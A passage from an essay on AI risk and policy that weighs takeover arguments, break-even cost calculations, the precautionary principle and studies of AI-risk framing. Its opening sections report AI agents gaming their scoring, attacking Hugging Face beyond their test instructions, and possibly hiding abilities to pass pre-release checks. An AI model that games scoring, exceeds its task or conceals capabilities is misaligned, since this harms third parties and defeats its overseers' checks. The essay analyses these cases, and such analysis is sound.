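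These incidents support parts of the default argument. The agents kept going when they met obstacles, did things nobody intended, and worked together in large numbers. Their interest in the scoring is also what we would expect from Cotra's story. Writers in Breakthrough Journal blamed ordinary causes, such as training that rewarded undetected cheating, but this is consistent with Cotra's argument that ordinary training can have this effect.

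On the other hand, nobody found a plan to take power, and the settings were unusual. An agent that is supposed to attack a simulated target and attacks a real one has gone badly beyond its instructions, but it would be more alarming if an agent doing a company's accounts had started attacking the company's suppliers.

There is also evidence that people can correct alignment failures. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research, had mitigated ten alignment failures they targeted. If this works more widely, safety research could speed up along with AI. Developers rate the risk from misalignment in their current models as low. People also contained the incidents, with no known deaths.

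None of this refutes Cotra, who expected visible problems to be fixable. Someone who accepts her argument might have given such repairs an 80% chance of succeeding, and someone who rejects it 90%. A reader who was undecided between the two should then go from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 47%,

which is hardly a change. The ten repairs are better evidence against the broader pessimism of MIRI's researchers, who doubt that even a well-funded crash programme could identify solutions that work. But the automated researchers knew which failures to work on, and the failures that matter most would be the ones that nobody had noticed.

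The developers' ratings are weaker evidence, because the developers have an interest in the answer and are rating present models, not superintelligence. The containment is reassuring about the agents of 2026, but OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended, and a more capable system might do much more in a week.

### What each side expected, and what would count against it

Evidence should move us most when it contradicts something that people predicted beforehand.

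| View | What it led people to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by default | Good behaviour in everyday use, with early deceptions too clumsy to seem threatening | Highly capable systems that stay honest when they have a real chance to take power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Companies and governments hand decisions to AI because their rivals do | Lasting limits on AI in fields where it would be cheaper than people |
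| Grace's replies | AI with limited aims that rarely does anything shocking | Systems that often seek power well beyond what their tasks require |
| AI as normal technology | Slow adoption, and control by ordinary means | Systems that escape well-run controls, or an economy transformed within a few years |

MIRI's researchers predicted that the first systems to deceive their testers would be bad at it, and that some observers would then wrongly dismiss the danger. The warning is sensible, but it can make their view very hard to test. If good behaviour is taken as a sign of concealment and clumsy misbehaviour as an early symptom, almost anything a present-day system does will seem to fit the view, and neither kind of behaviour can count as evidence for it.

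Cotra's story is easier to compare with events. In her version, Alex behaves almost perfectly until it can take over. By contrast, the agents of July 2026 attacked another company when they had no prospect of taking over anything, and they left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. This is mildly good news because it suggests that systems may make visible mistakes before they are capable of fatal ones, but it is less reassuring because people disagree about what the mistakes meant.

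Grace's imagined worlds have had mixed success. In one of them, customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, and agents played a small part in the economy, but companies now compete to sell agents. An attack on a website by seven hundred agents also seems surprising. Her suggestion that training will give AI values close enough to ours is still largely untested.

Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that several of the incidents happened in badly configured tests and that better security would have prevented them, as is usually true of accidents with normal technologies. But OpenAI and Anthropic have more expertise and more reason to be careful than most of their customers, and they still made these mistakes. Ordinary measures may be able to control AI, but that doesn't mean they will do so by default.

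Applying safety methods developed on one model, unchanged, to a much more capable one would be a better test than any of these incidents. If the methods kept working over several generations, and detected bad goals that independent teams had deliberately hidden in models, MIRI's argument about the "first critical try" would be much weaker. If each generation needed new methods because it had learned to get around the old ones, Cotra's argument would look much stronger.

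## Choosing policy when the default path is uncertain

Governments have to set AI policy before anyone has run such a test. As long as nobody can prove a technology safe or dangerous, policy depends heavily on which side has to provide the proof.

People's outlooks on technology turn into rules about who must prove what. Those who expect mostly good from a new technology ask its critics to prove harm, while those who expect grave harm ask its makers to prove safety. The two groups can therefore favour opposite policies on the same evidence. Similarly, if two walkers find a mushroom that neither recognises, one might eat it unless somebody shows that it is poisonous, while the other leaves it unless somebody shows that it is edible.

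Neither rule is right for every case. Walkers who have just had lunch lose very little by leaving the mushroom, but starving walkers might do better to eat it. A sensible policy depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is the rule that a serious possible harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. It has weak and strong forms. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it rules out one reason for delay but doesn't require anyone to act.

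The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in Wisconsin in 1998, is a stronger version of the precautionary principle. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The strongest versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it will do no damage.

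The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form as a truism. He rejects the strong form because it "leads in no direction at all", not because it leads to too much regulation. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. For example, long trials for a new drug protect people from its side effects, but some patients die waiting for it. The strong principle therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

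Sunstein gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. Around 2001, the government was deciding whether to lower the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The lower limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred, which is about $2 million to $40 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would close some water companies and leave people to dig wells with more arsenic in them, so "better safe than sorry" is an argument for either limit.

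*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle because it makes firms research the risks of what they sell. This is a real advantage, because a company that may sell a chemical until somebody proves it harmful has a good reason not to look for harm.

Sunstein himself says that everything depends on what the people with the burden of proof have to show. A company can't show that a drug will never hurt anyone, but it can show that the drug passed a particular trial. With a definite test, the strong principle becomes ordinary licensing, which many countries already use for drugs and aircraft, and Sunstein's objection is much weaker. Whoever designs the test still has to weigh the deaths that a stricter test would cause.

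### Permissionless innovation

*Permissionless innovation* is the rule that new technology is allowed unless someone has shown a serious harm. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction, mainly because restrictions prevent benefits that nobody sees. Until 1989, for example, the United States did not allow commercial use of the internet. A 1982 MIT handbook told students that sending email for profit over the internet's forerunner was antisocial and illegal. The people who made this rule meant well, but they could hardly have foreseen that it would hold back search engines and online shops.

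Thierer applies the rule to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022). He argues that people discover most faults in a complicated system by using it, so rules written in advance will forbid harmless things and miss some real dangers. He would rather rely on courts, product recalls and consumer protection law, which deal with harms after they happen.

One objection to relying on trial and error is that some harms can't be repaired, and people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Thierer partly accepts this. He allows the strictest controls where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life, and he thinks autonomous weapons qualify.

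With that exception, Thierer is much closer to the weak precautionary principle than the slogan suggests, and the remaining disagreement is about evidence. He says critics must prove that an AI system is risky with an analysis of costs and benefits, not merely suggest that it might be. That standard works well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because evidence will soon accumulate, but we might not get conclusive proof of the risk of a takeover like the one Cotra describes until it happens.

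### The Collingridge dilemma

Both rules assume that there is a good time to act. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there may not be, a problem known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, governments could control it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify the controls. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses and habits around the technology and, in his words, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

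*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the dilemma is real but that societies often manage it. A new factory process may emit only familiar pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the harm without understanding the process. Aviation is complicated and can fail disastrously, but a limited number of competent organisations run it, and engineers build in several layers of protection. Even in the successful cases, control often comes late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cut their emissions, and this delay was tolerable only because the damage was not sudden or irreversible.

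According to the article, risks are harder to manage when they arise in a newly discovered way, depend on how people react to the technology, or come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. All three descriptions fit AI quite well. But training the most capable models is more like aviation, since a few expert organisations do it in a few places. Governments should therefore find it easier to control how companies build these models than everything people do with them.

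Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma tend to neglect the remedies he proposed. He wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct, to keep alternatives available, and to avoid depending on a few very large units. For instance, a hospital can switch off a failing AI system if it has kept enough staff to work without it.

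In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei explains his change of position partly by the dilemma. In 2023 and 2024, he thought AI might become very dangerous but couldn't tell exactly how, so detailed laws might have created useless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported rules that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and any serious incidents. In 2026, he decided that there was enough evidence after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be a serious threat to computer security. He now wants binding regulation, but worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

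### The break-even rule

Governments can compare the two possible mistakes with a short calculation. As before, let *d* be the risk of a catastrophe without the measure under discussion. Let *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens, *C* the cost of the measure, and *f* the share of the risk that the measure removes. The expected loss is *dL* without the measure and *d*(1 − *f*)*L* with it, so the measure saves *dfL* on average. It is worth its cost if *dfL* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

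*d* > *C*/(*L* × *f*).

Take a measure that costs $200 billion and removes a quarter of the risk of a $20 trillion loss, which is roughly two thirds of what the United States produces in a year. The break-even risk is

$200 billion / ($20 trillion × 0.25) = 0.04,

or 4%. At that level the measure would cut the risk from 4% to 3%, and one percentage point of $20 trillion is $200 billion.

Under this rule, people can often agree on policy without agreeing on the size of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support this measure, while someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it. But that last person should support a measure that costs $1 billion and removes only one hundredth of the risk, because it breaks even at a risk of 0.5%.

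The rule needs the risk *without* the measure. An overall forecast may be lower because it already assumes that the government will act.

Many people would act somewhat below the break-even point. Sunstein notes that most would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. They buy insurance for the same reason.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing AI policy on calculations like these. Like Christiano, they point out that the risk estimates aren't based on past cases or a precise model. They add that the benefits a restriction would prevent are equally hard to measure. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They don't see how anyone could measure the harm of breaking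 that principle.

These are good reasons not to treat the 4% as exact, but a government still has to make a judgment. If it rejects the measure because nobody knows the risk, it acts as it would if it believed the risk was below 4%. The more damaging objection is that some restrictions might make a catastrophe *more* likely. If so, *f* is negative, and no estimate of the danger, however high, would justify the measure.

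### When the loss is irreversible

An economy can recover from a single loss of $20 trillion. If a catastrophe instead cut the world's output by $2 trillion a year forever, and we discounted future losses by 2% a year, the total would be $100 trillion. The same $200 billion measure would then break even at 0.8%.

The break-even risk is far lower for extinction. At only $1 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the measure would be worthwhile at a risk of one in 10,000. Counting future generations lowers the break-even risk further.

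If the loss is infinite, the calculation stops being useful, because the break-even point is zero and any measure that might reduce the risk even slightly is justified at any cost. One person could demand a ban on AI research in case AI kills everyone, and another could demand a crash programme to build AI in case nothing else can stop a plague that would kill everyone. The calculation would justify both demands, which leads back to Sunstein's paralysis. For losses this large, the cost of a measure matters less than whether it reduces the total risk of extinction from all causes.

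### When waiting brings information

A government can sometimes do better by waiting, even if the risk is above the break-even point. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that a technology is harmless and a one-in-four chance that it carries a 20% risk of the $20 trillion loss. The overall risk is 5%, so taking the $200 billion measure now would save $250 billion on average, for an expected net gain of $50 billion.

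But perhaps a year of research would show whether the danger is real, and the government could then spend the money only if it is. In the dangerous case, the measure would save $1 trillion and cost $200 billion, for a net gain of $800 billion. The chance of that case is one in four, so the expected gain from waiting is $200 billion, four times the gain from acting immediately.

This assumes that nothing terrible happens during the year and that the measure will work just as well at the end of it. If the companies will grow so much during the year that the measure could then remove less than 10% of the risk, instead of 25%, the government should act now. The Collingridge dilemma is that waiting improves our knowledge of *d* but usually reduces *f*.

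Narayanan and Kapoor give a good example of a case where waiting worked. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. More measurements settled whether it would hit, and nobody had to build a rocket. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is similar, because research could show that the true risk is zero.

I think the comparison is only partly right. An asteroid stays the same while astronomers measure it, and they had seven years. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a reassuring result may be out of date before anyone publishes it. And waiting brings information only if somebody pays for the research.

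Laws can also be hard to reverse, which is a reason to be cautious about restrictions. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by Deloitte, a consulting firm, which found that the US federal government had never updated 68% of its regulations. Acting early is less risky if a law expires unless legislators renew it.

### When the measure creates risks of its own

If a measure causes harm, we add the expected harm, *H*, to its cost, *C*, and the break-even point becomes (*C* + *H*)/(*L* × *f*).

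The $200 billion measure might be a licensing system that leaves the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies and officials. If this adds a 0.5% chance that they abuse their power and do $20 trillion of damage, *H* is $100 billion and the break-even point rises from 4% to 6%. If the system also delays for one year a cure that would save 20,000 lives a year, and we value each life at $10 million, the delay adds another $200 billion in harm and raises the break-even point to 10%.

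Narayanan and Kapoor expect concentration to cause technical problems as well. In the 2000s, malicious programs spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If thousands of products relied on one licensed AI model, a single flaw could affect them all. If only a few companies could build such models, only their employees would have enough access to study the models' safety thoroughly.

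Better design can reduce some of these harms. Amodei would let the government block a dangerous model, but only for a few specified risks and with protections against political favouritism. He would also make testing stricter for AI models and approval faster for medicines. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the American and European approval systems, and he fears that the drugs AI helps to discover will overwhelm those systems. A country that adopted both policies could slow AI down without necessarily delaying many cures.

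### Policies that both sides might accept

People whose estimates are on opposite sides of 4% can still support some of the same policies. Rikki Schlott, a libertarian columnist, moderated a conversation between Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur and optimist, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who expects disaster. Etzioni and Tegmark both wanted regulation, but Etzioni was "terrified" of what democracies might do when they regulate something they don't understand, especially out of fear.

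*Reporting and audits* are the easiest to agree on. Developers would have to tell the government about serious incidents, and outsiders would check the developers' safety claims. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the main public database of AI incidents currently relies on news reports, so it omits incidents that journalists missed or didn't think interesting. An optimist can accept a duty to report because it adds little burden and may show that the fears are exaggerated, but will object if it turns into a system of permits. A pessimist will accept it as a source of warnings, but not as a sufficient response, because warnings alone don't prevent harm.

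*Liability* makes companies pay for the damage they cause. It appeals to optimists because it allows experiments and punishes only actual harm. They will usually oppose making developers pay for all the harm their customers cause, because that might discourage useful products. Pessimists can support liability for ordinary accidents, where it gives companies a reason to be careful, but they will reject it as the main protection against catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers could pay. It can also be hard to prove that a particular AI system caused a particular harm.

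*Thresholds* impose stricter duties once a model reaches some level of computing power or ability. Under Amodei's proposal, any model above a certain amount of computing power would need independent tests in four areas: computer attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that did badly.

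Optimists and pessimists can agree on a threshold while disagreeing about what it will do. An optimist who doesn't expect models to fail the tests should expect the rule to impose little burden, while a pessimist who expects failures should expect it to stop those models.

Some optimists have already accepted this. In *The End of the AI Binary* (2026), Frazier, a legal scholar who wants AI to spread quickly, supports vetting the most capable models before release. He shifted his emphasis after tests by the UK's AI Security Institute found that unskilled attackers could use two new models for extensive computer attacks. He wants Congress, not the president alone, to set up the vetting system, with an expiry date and compulsory reviews. Three months earlier, in *The AI Future* (2026), he had made a more general case for trial programmes and expiry dates.

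An optimist should still object to a threshold that never moves, because a fixed limit will catch more and more ordinary products as computing power gets cheaper. A pessimist will object that a check before release may come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a system that hid its abilities might also pass the check. A pessimist will therefore want some of the duties to begin during training.

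*Resilience* means being able to limit the damage from a shock and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor make it the centre of their policy. They want governments to hire more technical experts, set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders such as software companies adopt AI. They also want to protect the free press and the labour market, which face other shocks besides AI. They call these "no regret" policies because they would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or something much more dangerous. (They still cost money, so someone should check that it wouldn't do more good elsewhere.)

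Both sides could accept most of that list. They will disagree about Narayanan and Kapoor's further proposal to encourage competition, partly by letting developers release models that anyone can download and modify. Optimists like this because it spreads power and helps more people build defences. Pessimists can reply that nobody can recall such a model once thousands of people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this policy could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

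A pessimist will also point out that resilience doesn't help against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. But *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right *because* AI isn't normal. It argues that if adversaries are getting better at attacking, it is especially important not to slow down defence.

*Favouring defensive technologies* takes this further, and is half of Bostrom's differential technological development. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme called "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for other things. He wanted to speed up technologies such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, which protect people without giving one authority control over everyone.

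Optimists can readily accept speeding up defensive technologies, but many will reject the other half of Bostrom's proposal, slowing dangerous ones, because somebody would have to decide which technologies to slow. Pessimists can accept both halves but may doubt that any defence would work against a superintelligent opponent.

Technologies are also hard to sort into defensive and offensive ones. An AI system that finds software flaws helps both companies that want to repair them and thieves who want to exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their models most capable of computer attacks from the general public, which could give defenders a head start. But Frazier reports that many American utilities and other essential services run software so old that its makers no longer repair it. A six-month head start won't help these organisations if they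 can't use it to secure their systems.

These policies make a good starting package, but agreement on them can hide how much the two sides still disagree. If each of the five removed 5% of the remaining risk, together they would remove about 23% of it. Someone who had put the risk at 1% would then put it at about 0.8% and might be satisfied. An estimate of 90% would fall only to about 70%, and a person who held it would think the package worth having but no substitute for a halt, which an optimist would still refuse to accept.

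### Counting only one kind of error

A regulator can mistakenly restrict something harmless or allow something disastrous. Allowing everything would avoid the first mistake and restricting everything would avoid the second, so judging a policy by only one of them, as people often do, doesn't show whether the policy is good.

Drug regulators have a particularly strong incentive to count the harms of approving a drug and overlook the harms of delaying one. People harmed by a dangerous drug, and their families, know whom to blame for approving it, but patients who die while a good drug is delayed may never learn that it could have saved them. An article in Communications of the ACM uses drug regulation to argue that ignoring an innovation's benefits can do more harm than allowing the innovation.

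Optimists make the opposite mistake when they list the inventions that regulation has held back and leave out products such as leaded petrol, which governments restricted too late. Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems useful only when people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. The case for permissionless innovation is selective in the same way if its supporters count every invention lost to regulation but none of the harms that early rules would have prevented.

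### Treating inaction as free

A government that does nothing about a 5% risk of a $20 trillion loss accepts an expected loss of $1 trillion. That expected loss won't appear in its budget, but the $200 billion measure to address the risk would, so doing nothing looks cheaper. It can also look neutral, because nobody has to formally approve it.

Supporters of a restriction can make the same mistake by thinking that a ban or a pause just leaves the world as it is. People are already dying of diseases that a new technology might cure. A government that pauses such a technology for a year should count those deaths against the pause, just as it should count the risk of a disaster against letting developers continue.

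## Finding out whether optimistic and pessimistic framings change priorities

People may count only one kind of error because they have heard only one kind of story about AI. A *framing* is a way of presenting a subject that draws attention to some parts of it and away from others. For example, an estate agent frames a house by showing buyers the garden first and the damp cellar last.

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people assess risk in public debate. Other critics worry that optimists lull people into ignoring the dangers. Complaints like these tend to combine three claims:

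- framings change what the public worries about,
- framings narrow the options that officials consider, and
- framings serve the interests of the people who spread them.

Any of these could be true without the others. A warning might frighten the public without influencing officials, or make its author famous without changing anyone's mind. The evidence also differs, since researchers have tested framings on the public in experiments but have mostly studied officials by reading documents.

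### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction complaint on 10,800 people in three online experiments. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

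Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The experiments took place in February 2024 (3,000 Americans), May 2024 (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons) and June 2024 (4,800 Americans). The June experiment repeated the earlier measurements. Here is how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating:

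| Rating | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If warnings of extinction distracted people, the last three rows should be negative. Only one figure is, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test on a larger group. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those tests would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 remained significant, though −0.42 came very close.

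Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They still worried most about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, even after reading about existential risks.

The experiments have two important limits. People answered straight after reading five short items, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. They also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could raise every rating at once. Someone can rate both the boiler and the car brakes nine out of ten for urgency and still have the money for only one repair. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, which come closer to a forced choice, but their published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. Hoes is suitably cautious in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense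 of alertness to present ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and says people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. Some campaigners have reached a similar view by testing messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a consultancy held in July and August 2026. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. This suggests that a single message about both kinds of danger can appeal to people, but focus groups are small, and people who like a message may not act on it.

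Longer texts can change opinions too. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found that it made little difference. They also gave 100 people extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and analysed the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their expectations about AI replacing workers hardly changed, which is further evidence against distraction. Surprisingly, the results didn't clearly show whether they had become more worried about humans losing control.

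Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after, without a control group. They also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, so some of the lost confidence may come from the change in questions.

The public event at Harvard has similar limits. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and some of the change may not last.

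Of these experiments, the best test of *optimism*'s effect is about the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a text about how AI can save energy, a text about how much energy it uses, or no text. They measured participants' beliefs and policy views on scales from −100 to 100.

The optimistic text raised people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the pessimistic one lowered it by about 29. Support for regulating AI companies changed only about a fifth as much. It rose by 5.4 points after the pessimistic text and fell by 4.2 after the optimistic one, though the fall could easily be due to chance. Whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

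Support for subsidies rose by 15 points after people read the optimistic text, but the text described energy savings in buildings and the subsidy was for AI-controlled heating and cooling. People may simply have wanted what they had just read about. A text about electricity bills may also affect people quite differently from one about extinction.

Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, and those about jobs and children did best. They work for organisations with an interest in mobilising the public, which gave them good reason to want an accurate answer, but perhaps also a preference for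 a particular one. If they are right, warnings of extinction are less likely to crowd out other causes than critics fear.

### What officials consider

Even if voters can worry about two dangers at once, a parliament may have time to pass a bill on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to political agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. It also describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms harder to see.

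Researchers who study this often use the idea of a *sociotechnical imaginary*, from the work of Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. It is a vision of a desirable future, to be reached through science and technology, that a group shares, expresses in public and builds into its institutions. If most people in a country imagine a good future as one with a car for every family, the transport ministry will hire road engineers. Those engineers will rarely suggest trams, because fewer people think of them, even though nobody has banned them.

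In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for such visions in one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on AI's present harms to marginalised people.

Andreessen's manifesto, published in October 2023, is a good example of technological optimism. He argues that everything good depends on growth, and that only technology can supply growth without limit. He claims there is no material problem that "cannot be solved with more technology". He thinks markets and inventions feed each other in a "techno-capital machine", which makes energy and intelligence ever more abundant. He also describes markets as a way of taking care of strangers. He sees stagnation, fear and excessive regulation as the enemies,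 and often dismisses critics as Luddites or communists.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts on four dimensions.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control superintelligence | Growing abundance | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Society and its values | Safety comes first, since everyone loses if AI is misaligned | Entrepreneurs bring progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities should share in decisions and get paid for their part in research |
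| Science and technology | Can bring great progress or destroy humanity | The way to solve problems | Always political, and sometimes best left unbuilt |
| Who can change the outcome | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities that organise and resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. I think this stretches the word too far. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation isn't a fatalist. MIRI's forecast is conditional, and so is DAIR's, which they read as saying that AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist. Both are claims about a default path. They acknowledge that Andreessen rejects determinism outright, although he does write as if free markets could lead only one way.

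More usefully, they observe that each text offers its readers one main remedy. Someone who read only Andreessen would never learn that a well-designed safety test might help, and someone who read only MIRI might not think of compensating people whom AI has already harmed, but officials read more than one text.

The comparison can't show an effect on policy, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't explain how these ideas reach policymakers. One text also can't represent a whole camp. Dario Amodei, for example, shares some of MIRI's fears but opposes a halt, so using one of his essays in the comparison would have led to a different remedy.

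Oldenburg and Papyshev see deterministic thinking in the 2023 US executive order on AI and the EU's 2024 AI Act. But *The Problem* came out in 2025, so it can't have influenced either, though older versions of its argument might have. Oldenburg and Papyshev also praise the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies catastrophic risks alongside misuse and bias, for balancing long-term concerns with current harms. We would expect the opposite if the narrowing claim were true.

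Other researchers have studied documents closer to government, and Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise two of these studies. In 2023 Onur Bakiner examined 302 submissions on the draft of the AI Act. He found that respondents disagreed about what AI is, how far law can guide technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene. Many also disagreed with the lawmakers. Officials therefore received a wide range of views, which weakens the claim that one framing had driven out the rest. But we can't tell from the submissions which views officials took seriously.

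In 2022 Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four described AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the government had to lead. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the promises in such strategies can lock a country into its plans, because a government that has invested money needs to show a return. A minister who has promised a thousand AI start-ups will also find it awkward to lower that target.

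Yet the four strategies differed in their political, economic and cultural aims, so believing that AI was inevitable didn't lead to a single policy. It may, however, have led governments to rule out doing without AI. To find out, we would need to know whether any of the four governments had considered doing without it before their officials started calling AI inevitable.

Officials can also reject a framing they hear. Members of the UK's House of Lords said that fears for humanity's existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. They still wouldn't rule out a catastrophe. Policy documents can also combine dramatic framings with modest ones. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, quotes earlier research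 that found "strong" stories, about superintelligence or the transformation of society, mixed with "weak" ones about particular uses of AI.

### Who gains from each framing

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, says that warnings about the distant future suit the AI industry. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that speculation about superintelligence now constrains policy, because people begin by supposing that it might arrive and end up planning as if it will. They then debate how to align superintelligence when, it says, they should be debating which AI systems people want and who should build them.

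This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats superintelligence as certain. It doesn't apply to people who want to ban superintelligence, since they treat its arrival as a choice.

Loi and colleagues add that long-term risks don't threaten a company's profits. If AI stays under control, the company makes money, and if AI destroys humanity, profits no longer matter. But in the meantime, a government that believed the warnings might limit training or forbid a release, and either would cost the company a great deal. The argument applies better to vague warnings than to those that come with a demand to stop.

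They also describe how funding and staff placements bring these ideas into politics. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on a broad AI policy. These facts show that Katz had access to Heinrich, which is usually necessary for influence, but they don't show that Katz changed what Heinrich wanted in 2024.

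A related charge is that warnings help the largest AI companies. A product that might end the world must be powerful, so a warning can also advertise it to investors. Fear might also lead to licensing rules that only big companies can afford to follow. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

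*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges this kind of argument. Interest in extinction and investment in AI rose together, but ChatGPT could explain both. It persuaded investors that AI would be profitable, and the faster development that followed gave other people more reason to worry. The paper also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and that certain agreements at OpenAI seem designed to restrict discussion of every kind of harm. A company that used talk of extinction to distract from other harms would have little reason to restrict that talk. The paper accepts, however, that executives can distract from present harms by resisting regulation while recommending that the industry regulate itself.

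The results from Hou and colleagues also fit poorly with the advertising theory, because their readers came away with a lower opinion of AI, and an advertisement is meant to raise it. Investors may react differently, though, and nobody in that experiment was deciding whether to buy shares.

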